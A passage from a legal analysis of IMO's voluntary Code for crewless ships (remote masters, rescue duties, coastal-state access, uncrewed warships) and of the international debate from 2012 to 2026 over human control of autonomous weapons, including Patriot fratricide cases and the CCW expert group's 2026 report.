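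This resembles the deeming clause in the 1968 Road Convention, except that the parties to that convention amended their treaty, while IMO has only adopted a recommendation about how to read one. The recommended reading stretches the treaty's wording. A chartroom is a few steps from the bridge, and if a data link is enough to make an office on another continent directly associated with the bridge, the words "physically present" no longer require much. According to IMO, one delegation objected in May 2026 that there was too little experience with remote centres to make the decision and wanted to wait for evidence from actual operations, but the working group kept the provision.

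Most of the Code's other rules on remote centres are practical. Each centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates. Two places must not be able to control a ship at once, and both the ship and the centre should display which one has control. A master who takes over needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before becoming responsible for the ship. If the link fails or an intruder compromises the centre, the ship should go into a fallback state or pass to another control location.

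### A distress call to an empty ship

Suppose a crewless bulk carrier crossing the South Atlantic receives a distress alert from a yacht forty miles away and relays it to the master on duty at a remote operations centre. SOLAS requires the master of a ship "in a position to be able to provide assistance" to go with all speed to help, and the MASS Code applies that duty to a master ashore.

The master can acknowledge the alert, inform the rescue services and change course about as well from an office as from a bridge. A crewless ship might even go where a crewed one would not, because Article 98 excuses a master from putting the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger, and here only the ship is at risk. On arrival, the carrier can shelter the yacht from the wind and relay messages.

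Getting exhausted people up the side of a large cargo ship is much harder without a crew to launch a boat or haul them up. Under the Code, each ship should have its own rescue plan, and any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use without a crew. Survivors should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote centre. These provisions don't specify how the ship would recover someone who cannot climb.

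An owner might therefore argue that a ship with no means of recovering people is not "able to provide assistance" and has no duty to try. The wording leaves some room for this argument, and the Code's rescue plan applies only when the master is "obligated" to help. But a flag state that accepted it would let owners escape the duty through ship design. Flag states would do better to require whatever help the ship can give, even if that is only standing by until another vessel comes, and to refuse approval to a ship without a credible rescue plan.

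A successful rescue creates a different problem. Under the manning chapter, the master should be physically present when there are persons on board, which is impossible to arrange for survivors picked up in mid-ocean. The search and rescue chapter is instead written on the basis that survivors will talk to a remote centre. The two provisions are compatible only if the rule on presence is limited to people the operator planned to carry. IMO could state this limit in the binding version.

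The worst case is an alert that arrives while the link is down. The ship's radio receives it, but nobody knows about the yacht. The duty under SOLAS begins when the master receives the information, so the master has probably not breached it, unless receipt by the ship's computer counts. ICAO accepted periods when nobody can command a remotely piloted aircraft, but the main concern was the danger the aircraft itself might cause, whereas a ship's master also has a duty to help strangers. In busy waters another vessel would probably respond, but on an empty route the carrier may be the only one within reach.

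### Why the Code is voluntary, and until when

IMO says it made the code voluntary at first so that governments could test its use before it becomes mandatory. It could have gone straight to a binding code by adding a chapter to SOLAS, since tacit acceptance makes such amendments fairly quick. It did not, partly because there are few crewless ships to learn from. Japan's current trials, for example, use four vessels and two remote centres.

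Because the code is voluntary, it could also take effect sooner, about six weeks after its adoption. SOLAS amendments that the Committee adopted at the same session will not take effect until January 2028.

Delegations could also postpone questions they had not settled. A Saudi proposal on how people and automation interact went onto the list for later. One state wanted the preamble to emphasize liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave too little weight to the human element and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries.

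The Code is not binding, but it is applied through SOLAS, a binding treaty that allows a flag state to grant exemptions and accept equivalent arrangements. Under the Code, the applicant lists and justifies each departure from the ordinary rules, and the flag state records the resulting exemptions or equivalents on the ship's SOLAS certificates. Flag states already had these powers before the Code, but their only guidance on using them for autonomous ships was a set of interim guidelines on trials.

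The next stage is an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the Code works in practice. Under the Committee's road map, drafting of the binding code begins in 2028. The Committee would adopt it by 1 July 2030, along with a new chapter XVI of SOLAS, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's earlier target had been 2028. Several delegations called even the new dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and IMO notes that the 2030 target for adoption may need to be reconsidered. The group also ran out of time to design the experience-building phase and left that to a meeting in December 2026.

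A binding chapter of SOLAS would not change Rule 5 or the STCW Convention. The Committee plans to issue guidance during the experience-building phase on training and watchkeeping for remote crews, and to set mandatory standards at a later date.

### In other countries' waters

In its resolution, IMO urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of MASS if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and with any additional measures needed in the governments' own waters. One delegation reserved its state's right to regulate the ships' entry.

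It is uncertain whether a coastal state can keep crewless ships out of its territorial sea. UNCLOS gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage there, and under Article 21 the state may not apply its own rules on their design, manning or equipment unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. The state could argue that the generally accepted rule still requires people on board. The shipowner could point to the MASS Code, but a voluntary code a few months old is weak evidence of general acceptance. The owner's case will be stronger after 2032 if the mandatory code takes effect on schedule.

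Friedman raises two further problems with UNCLOS. The first is that sensors on a MASS might unintentionally gather information about the coastal state, so that the ship's passage would no longer be innocent. However, Article 19 covers acts "aimed at" collecting information to the prejudice of a state's defence or security, wording that is difficult to apply to accidental collection. The second is that the convention defines pollution as something introduced "by man", so a spill caused by software might not count. But the definition includes indirect introduction, and people who send a ship to sea with a faulty program have at least indirectly caused any spill that results from the fault.

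### Whether an uncrewed naval vessel is a warship

The MASS Code does not apply to navies, so it does not resolve whether a crewless vessel can be a warship under Article 29 of UNCLOS. That article defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears that state's external marks, is "under the command of an officer duly commissioned by the government" and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

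A vessel can be immune from other states' jurisdiction without meeting this definition, because UNCLOS also protects government ships on non-commercial service. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea. The Pentagon demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel". China's defence ministry, which called it an unidentified device, returned it within a week, and neither government had to decide whether it was a warship.

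Warship status matters more for what a vessel may do to other ships. On the high seas, warships may stop and board a foreign ship suspected of piracy. Other government vessels may do so only if they are clearly marked and their state has authorized them. In wartime, only warships may traditionally exercise belligerent rights, such as capturing enemy merchant ships.

Under the US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations, an officer and crew may command and man a vessel remotely. Raul Pedrozo, a US naval lawyer, has defended the same reading, arguing that Article 29 does not require the officer or crew to be on board. Lawyers who disagree rely on the word "manned", which ordinarily describes a ship with people on board. They can also argue that it is contradictory to call a vessel both unmanned and manned by a crew.

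The purpose of the definition supports the American reading, at least for remotely controlled vessels. The requirements of command and discipline date from a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships, which followed the abolition of privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade. Governments wanted to ensure that a state answered for violence at sea. Naval personnel at a console are under the same discipline as those on deck, and the state answers for them equally. The reading is much harder to extend to a vessel that chooses its own actions for weeks, because an officer might still be said to command it, but its crew is difficult to identify. Navies can avoid the problem with small craft by treating them as equipment of the warship that launched them.

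No treaty body is working on Article 29, so its meaning will probably depend on what navies do and whether other states object. However it is interpreted, some of a warship's powers require people. To check a suspect ship's papers under Article 110, the warship sends a boat "under the command of an officer". An uncrewed vessel has nobody to send, but it can still fire a weapon, and Article 29 does not regulate how it selects a target.

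## Weapons law from 2012 to 2023: the debate over meaningful human control

No treaty on armed conflict requires a weapon to have an operator. In road traffic and shipping, written requirements hindered the use of autonomous systems, and governments looked for ways to satisfy or loosen those requirements. Campaigners on weapons instead wanted to add a requirement for human control that no earlier treaty had spelled out. Several military powers answered that the existing rules were enough. By 2023 governments had agreed on eleven brief principles but no new law.

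### Duties that fall on people

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the military advantage of destroying a bridge with the harm to families who live beside it, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

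Article 57 gives that job to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If they learn during the attack that the target is not military or that the attack would be disproportionate, they must cancel or suspend it. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.

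At a 2014 meeting of experts, the law professor Marco Sassòli said that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law" (the law of armed conflict). The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) quoted the remark and added that machines do not apply legal rules but run a process whose results a commander has to anticipate. This is hard to dispute, but it does not resolve the debate over human control. Unlike an empty car, which may have no driver, every weapon has someone who sent it, so the rules always have a person to address. Governments disagree about how much that person must know and how close to the moment of firing they must decide.

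The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from an article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires each party developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the closest that weapons law comes to a licensing test, and it applies to the weapon rather than the operator. States need not publish their reviews, and Britain does not.

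### Mines that nobody watches

Weapons that fire unattended are much older than computers. In 1907, governments at The Hague agreed a convention on submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The parties conceded in the preamble (as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) that it was "impossible to forbid" these mines, so they restricted them. Drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them", and anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose. States that used anchored mines had to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to announce the danger zone as soon as the military situation allowed.

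The convention applied only when every state fighting a war had joined it. According to the law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since, but it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

Landmine rules also limit how long the weapons stay active. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the 1907 and 1996 limits as precedents for autonomous weapons. A separate 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines for its parties. It defines them as mines that explode through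 the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so the ban does not cover a charge that a soldier sets off by command.

Both sides of the later debate can use these precedents. States have long accepted some weapons that strike without anyone choosing the particular victim, so it is hard to argue that the law has always required a human decision about each target. But states did not think the general rules on attacks were enough for such weapons, so they wrote special limits, and most states eventually decided that one kind of mine had to be banned.

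### The phrase and its first years

The modern debate began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons the same month. An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

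The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper about British policy. A minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that someone always sets a machine's mission, so a promise of human control means little unless it specifies how much.

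The group proposed three requirements for each attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for selecting an object as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36's later memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), gave an example of inadequate control in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else.

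Diplomats took up the subject quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April, a UN rapporteur called for national moratoria in May, and 117 CCW parties decided in November to hold a meeting of experts. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. UNIDIR reported that at the first meeting many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. By the third, Human Rights Watch (2016) saw "emerging agreement" that the concept should be a central topic.

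The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because people could disagree about what it meant. UNIDIR noticed that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether people had to control the attack, the weapon or only some of its functions. The four most influential accounts of the idea lead to different conclusions about a weapon that armies already use.

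### A Patriot battery in automatic mode

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working on it as a US Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are much easier to misidentify.

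Automatic mode is useful against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to take part in each step of the interception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, two of Patriot's eleven engagements of supposed ballistic missiles hit friendly aircraft, the first a British Tornado. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired.

Under this arrangement, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

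The mistake did not violate the rule of distinction, which protects civilians but does not protect pilots from their own side. If the aircraft had been an airliner, lawyers would have asked whether the people in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires.

### Control over each attack

Under Article 36's account, automatic mode may be acceptable, because the group accepts that one attack can involve several objects. If a crew switches the system on because missiles are approaching, knows what the radar will treat as a missile and what else is in the air, and switches it off afterwards, the crew has arguably decided on a single attack. Article 36 analysed sensor-fused artillery shells in a similar way. These shells search a small area for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The commander controls them by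 choosing the area and the time, though a school bus could also match.

The F-18 case fails the test because the person who took a positive action did not know that it would start an attack or that the target was false. The Army's board of inquiry still recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight. An army can evidently hold someone accountable without giving that person much control, which is a reason to treat information as the most important of the three requirements.

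The account appeals to campaigners because it puts a person's decision close to the harm, but it is hard to settle how much that person must know. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that many attacks can't be aborted, since nobody can recall even a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors. They preferred Article 36's word "adequate", which they took to mean enough information for a person to judge whether the action is lawful.

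Requiring a person to approve each shot can also make matters worse. *When the world's at stake*, an essay in War on the Rocks, gives the example of ships' self-defence systems, which may have to react faster than any person can. The argument is persuasive when a missile is about to hit a ship, but much weaker for an attack on a town, where the attacker can usually wait.

### Control over the weapon's whole life

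The second approach spreads human control across a weapon's design, testing, purchase, training and use. Britain set out a version in an August 2018 paper on "human machine touchpoints" (archived by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will). Long before a battle, people make many of the decisions that determine what a weapon will hit, and some of these are easier to make well in an office than under fire.

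Patriot's history supports this. Studies from before the system entered service in 1984 found that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. Crews were initially instructed not to use it. The Army's attitude changed after it used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned about the risks in 1992, without effect. By 2003 the crews were doing what they had been trained to do, and an approval button would have corrected only a small part of the problem.

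But the same history shows that control exercised early can be lost. The people who understood the software's limits were not the ones giving orders in Iraq, and the original instructions no longer protected anyone. Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and concluded that whether control is meaningful depends on what operators can do at the point of use. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. They also examined the destruction of three airliners, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. A crew chose to fire at that aircraft, so leaving the decision to a human does not guarantee protection either.

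Some writers would rely more on the earlier stages. As its subtitle suggests, the article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* considers "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control, and it cites research showing that fighters under time pressure overlook relevant information. Certification makes sense for a weapon with a narrow task in a predictable setting, but a commander cannot learn from it whether refugees have moved into the target area since the tests.

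### American policy: judgment rather than control

The US directive of 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The argument for using "judgment" rather than "control" is that a soldier may control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, exercising almost no judgment. A missile that steers itself gives the pilot less control over its path but may carry out the pilot's decision more accurately.

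The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW, treats the central issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This view allows considerable autonomy. The United States (2020) listed among possible uses a weapon that selects specific targets the operator did not know about when activating it.

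American policy readily allows a Patriot battery to fire at a real ballistic missile. The 2012 directive exempted supervised systems from its special senior review if they defended bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attack and did not select people as targets. The F-18 engagement violates the policy more clearly than critics of the American wording might expect, because the officer intended to prepare and the machine fired.

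The word "appropriate" is less helpful before something goes wrong. The Army presumably thought its use of automatic mode was appropriate until it lost an aircraft. Because the standard varies with context, someone has to decide what each context requires, and the directive leaves that decision to the department that wants the weapon. Article 36 admitted that "meaningful" was also vague and said any adjective would need further definition.

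### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include machines and set two conditions.

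The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who can understand its capabilities and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

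A Patriot battery that intercepts a real missile aimed at a town may satisfy both conditions even if no one approved the shot. Tracking failed in the F-18 case because the battery responded to interference rather than to the overwhelming reason everyone had not to kill an American pilot. Tracing is harder to assess. The officer who gave the order did not grasp what it would do. Hawley understood the danger but had no authority over the batteries, and the commanders with that authority had trusted the system naively, by Hawley's account. Several people could be blamed, but it is hard to find one who both understood the danger and had a role in the decision.

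This account explains better than the others why the soldier with the fire button lacks control, since that soldier's presence adds no sensitivity to reasons. It also implies that a weapon acting alone could be under better human control than one with a tired operator, which many campaigners would reject. A commander's own reasons may be bad, and the theory avoids calling a weapon that follows orders to commit a massacre well controlled only by referring to *relevant moral* reasons. Negotiators would have to agree on which reasons those are. The theory is useful for diagnosing failures but would be difficult to write into a treaty that inspectors could apply.

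Amoroso and Tamburrini propose something closer to a legal rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They would require strict human control by default and allow less only for exceptions that states agree on internationally. Defence against incoming missiles is an obvious candidate. That exception would keep Patriot's use in missile defence legal without making it a model for every other weapon.

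### Whether the law already requires human judgement

Article 36 (2014) called human control "implicit in existing international law", and two years later it argued this from the text of Additional Protocol I. The Protocol's rules apply to each "attack", so a person must assess the military advantage of each one in the circumstances at the time and be able to cancel it. On this reading, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. This applies however well the machine performs, because even a perfect machine is not among "those who plan or decide" on an attack.

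The protocol's weak point is its definition of attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which sets no maximum duration or area. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a sea for a month could claim to have decided on a single attack. Article 51 prevents part of this by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single objective. The text is much less definite outside populated areas. The NGO Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack until the human judgement was too general to protect anyone, and weapons reviews could not prevent that because reviewers would be using the stretched concept.

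State practice does not support the strictest reading. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least thirty countries with supervised defensive systems that need no approval for each target, and these systems had been in service for decades without serious legal challenge. Those states would probably not have bought them if they believed that Article 57 required a separate decision on every target. Bode and Watts worry that such practice is creating an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable. Legally, the practice can show how states interpret the rules for missiles approaching a ship or base, but it is little evidence of how they interpret the rules for weapons that search for people.

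Other critics thought the existing law was inadequate on any reading. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it insufficient and urged CCW parties to work towards a new protocol. The British government had promised to keep weapons under human control but opposed a treaty. Article 36 argued that if ministers thought the law already prohibited attacks without such control, they should support an instrument that made this explicit, and that if they thought it did not, the case for a new rule was even stronger.

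Governments that opposed new law argued that existing law was adequate. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) described the law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. On this view, legality depends on how a commander uses a weapon, and a general rule on control might prohibit uses that would otherwise be lawful or even spare civilians. The United States (2019) argued that the new technologies could reduce civilian casualties. Horowitz and Scharre similarly asked what problem an additional rule would solve if a weapon can meet every existing one. The possible answers they identified were gaps in accountability, moral responsibility for killing, and weapons that behave lawfully until they malfunction on a large scale.

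Supporters of a treaty also faced the difficulty that troubled reformers of the 1949 Road Convention, because proposing to require human control suggests that existing law does not require it. Drafters could describe a new treaty as a clarification, as Britain did with Article 34bis of the 1968 Road Convention, but states that had denied the requirement for years would have little reason to agree.

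On balance, existing law requires a person to exercise judgement about an attack, and it would be hard to call someone who presses a button without information a decision-maker under Article 57. The law does not settle how large an attack can be, and most of the practical disagreement is about that question.

### Eleven principles in 2019

In December 2016 the CCW's parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group first met in November 2017 and, like the parties, works by consensus. At its April 2018 meeting, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), and about two dozen other states saw no need for any at that time. China said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production.

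Because a treaty was out of reach, the experts wrote eleven principles, which the CCW's parties adopted in November 2019 as an annex to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions on their use because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A responsible chain of human command has to ensure accountability. States should review new weapons, assess risks and guard against hacking and theft, and nobody should treat the technology as if it were human. The last principle endorses the CCW as the place to deal with the subject.

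Ten of the eleven guiding principles were almost unchanged from the previous year, as Article 36 (2019) observed. The new one says that human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law. How much interaction is needed depends on the context and the weapon. This principle is close to the British life-cycle account and shares the American flexibility about context. The text does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a human decision about each attack.

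The principles are non-binding and record little agreement on what Article 57 means, except that its duties fall on people. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017 and presented the principles as one. Governments that wanted a treaty saw the principles as a starting point, while those that did not saw them as a reason to go no further.

Little changed in the next few years. In 2021 the GGE could not agree on conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States were to decide at that December's review conference whether to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) expected the adequacy of existing law to dominate the conference. The states decided to continue discussions instead. Britain opposed a treaty, but its policy had become more specific. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, found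 useful detail on human control scattered through Britain's statements and thought many states could agree on it.

In its May 2023 report, the GGE was more concrete, saying that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators properly. Article 36 had described these controls, among others, ten years earlier. The report did not use the word "meaningful", and the GGE's later draft text also avoids it, referring instead to "context-appropriate" judgement and control. The report set no maximum duration, whereas the delegates of 1907 had agreed on one hour for a drifting mine.

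## Weapons law from late 2023 to November 2026: a draft text and a two-year mandate

In May 2023 the GGE recommended limits on autonomous weapons in general terms. That November the CCW's parties asked the group for something closer to a draft. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a part of a later document, such as a definition or a duty. That document could be a binding protocol to the CCW or a set of guidelines, so governments could work on the same paragraphs whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one. They put off deciding its legal form until the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

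Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group, which met for ten days in each of the three years. In 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft that changed as delegations commented on it, with a numbered box for each subject. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the wording that delegations had provisionally accepted by December 2025, on the condition that no part was final until the whole text was. In July 2026 he circulated the first version of a final report containing the elements, and the group adopted the report on 4 September.

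### Which weapons the text covers

Box I contained the definition, which diplomats call a "characterization". In the final version, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and technological components, can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. This summary comes from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

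A few hours before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out the delegations' understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapons by their design purpose or main function, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by calling a product defensive. On this reading, a Patriot battery seems to qualify even when its crew approves every shot, because it can also fire automatically. A government could reply that in such cases the crew has chosen the target and when to fire.

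A weapon is outside the definition if people choose a "specific group of targets" for it. In den Bosch also explained this phrase: the people planning the attack must have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If a commander identifies a column of tanks and sends missiles to destroy it, the missiles are outside the definition. If the commander sends the same missiles to search a valley for tanks, they are inside it, because the commander has chosen only a category of target and the missiles select which tanks to hit. This distinction is useful because earlier debates had never drawn one. However, it determines only which weapons the text covers, and a weapon inside the definition may still be lawful.

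### Prohibitions

Supporters of new rules wanted a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also wanted to confine the others to objectives that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bridge or a house becomes a military objective only through its use or location, so a machine would have to judge from the circumstances whether it had become one.

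The final report contains neither proposal. It also omits a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, although the ICRC said such a ban had found broad support throughout the three years. At a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the group had weakened the language on prohibitions and had not even restated the existing rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France told the same meeting that the report contained clear prohibitions. Both accounts can be true if the remaining prohibitions only repeat what the law already forbids for any weapon. This seems to be the case, since the ICRC said that the report mostly recalled general rules.

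On 3 September, the consensus rule led to the deletion of an entire paragraph that, according to Austria, had dealt with manufacturing among other matters. Some delegations would not accept the verb "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" might have suggested that states' existing duties were optional. In den Bosch therefore dropped the paragraph and said it could return in future negotiations, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss but did not block the report over it.

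Several other paragraphs use "must". Türkiye accepted the word only after stating for the record that "must" described only the obligations each state already had. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that its consent did not mean it recognized these duties as customary law.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

For most of the three years, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners used. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported technical debates about the meaning of the draft's phrase in September 2025, and a Reuters story carried by ThePrint described it as still in the draft in March 2026. At the final session the wording became "control and human judgment".

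In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgment, so "control" could include control by software, such as a program that keeps a drone inside a set boundary. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear elsewhere that people exercise the control. Italy noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly.

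The removal of "context-appropriate" probably helped campaigners less than it might seem. An army could have used the qualifier to argue that its own context called for very little control, but the report ties control and judgment to compliance with the law of armed conflict, and what compliance takes depends on the circumstances anyway. Türkiye recorded its view that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide on its form.

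This wording also gives human control a narrower purpose than many campaigners wanted, which is to ensure that armies obey the law. People who think it wrong for a machine to kill a person, however accurately, want control for a different reason. Cuba, Ireland and Panama regretted that the group deleted its references to ethical considerations.

### The measures behind the phrase

The report lists ways for people to exercise control. States should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration and area, and on the types of target, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Most of these measures build on the GGE's 2023 report, and the new report still sets no maximum duration or area.

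| Subject | What the group agreed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes during a mission | Limits on targets, time and area | Human authorization when the system would materially change its mission or targets |
| Understanding the weapon | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects | Requirements that it be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable |
| Legal review | Review of new weapons according to each state's obligations | A further review after modification |
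| Accountability | Nobody can transfer it to a machine | Detail on how to establish it in practice |

The first omission may have been made in the final hours of negotiation. Early on the evening of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a sub-paragraph on functions within "mission parameters" that a person had authorized. A week later, Norway and France listed limits on changing those parameters among the missing elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

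The loss is serious. A commander who limits a weapon to radar stations in one valley has real control over it, but much less if the weapon can then switch to attacking vehicles in the next valley. Türkiye wanted to protect functions such as navigation and self-defence, which a weapon may have to perform too quickly for anyone to approve. A rule covering only material changes of target would probably not have affected navigation. Self-defence is a harder case, because it can mean attacking something new.

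According to Ireland, the chair's draft of 5 June included reliability, predictability and traceability. Australia wanted to soften the related requirements with the word "adequately", arguing that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform a person's judgement, according to another United Nations transcript. This was a reasonable compromise, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. But the group dropped the terms after some delegations objected that they had no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict.

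The draft still requires that people can understand how the weapon will behave in different circumstances. An earlier version required states to ensure that they did, but In den Bosch changed it because understanding is difficult to guarantee. When the Patriot battery shot down the F-18, the system would arguably have met the weaker standard, because Hawley understood the dangers of automatic mode. It would have failed a standard that required the officer giving the order to understand the system.

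Traceability also affects accountability, the subject of Box V. Affirming that a person remains responsible does little good if nobody can reconstruct why a weapon selected a target. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on both traceability and accountability. The United States and France agreed that the review of modified systems needed more work. Such review matters more for these weapons than for a rifle because a software update can change how they select targets.

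### What the report changes in law

The September report creates no legal obligations. It would also be a weak subsequent agreement on what older treaties mean, for instance on who "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are in Additional Protocol I. The governments that adopted it were parties to the CCW, and some, including Türkiye and the United States, have not joined the protocol. Those that have joined did not state a shared reading of that provision, and Türkiye expressly denied that the text added anything to existing law.

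Its political value is greater. Russia, the United States, China, Israel and India all joined a consensus that control and human judgment are necessary for compliance with the law, and a government that later denied this would have to explain what had changed. The United States considered the definition and the explanation of control the two main advances. Norway thought the report had clear shortcomings but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

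### How support grew

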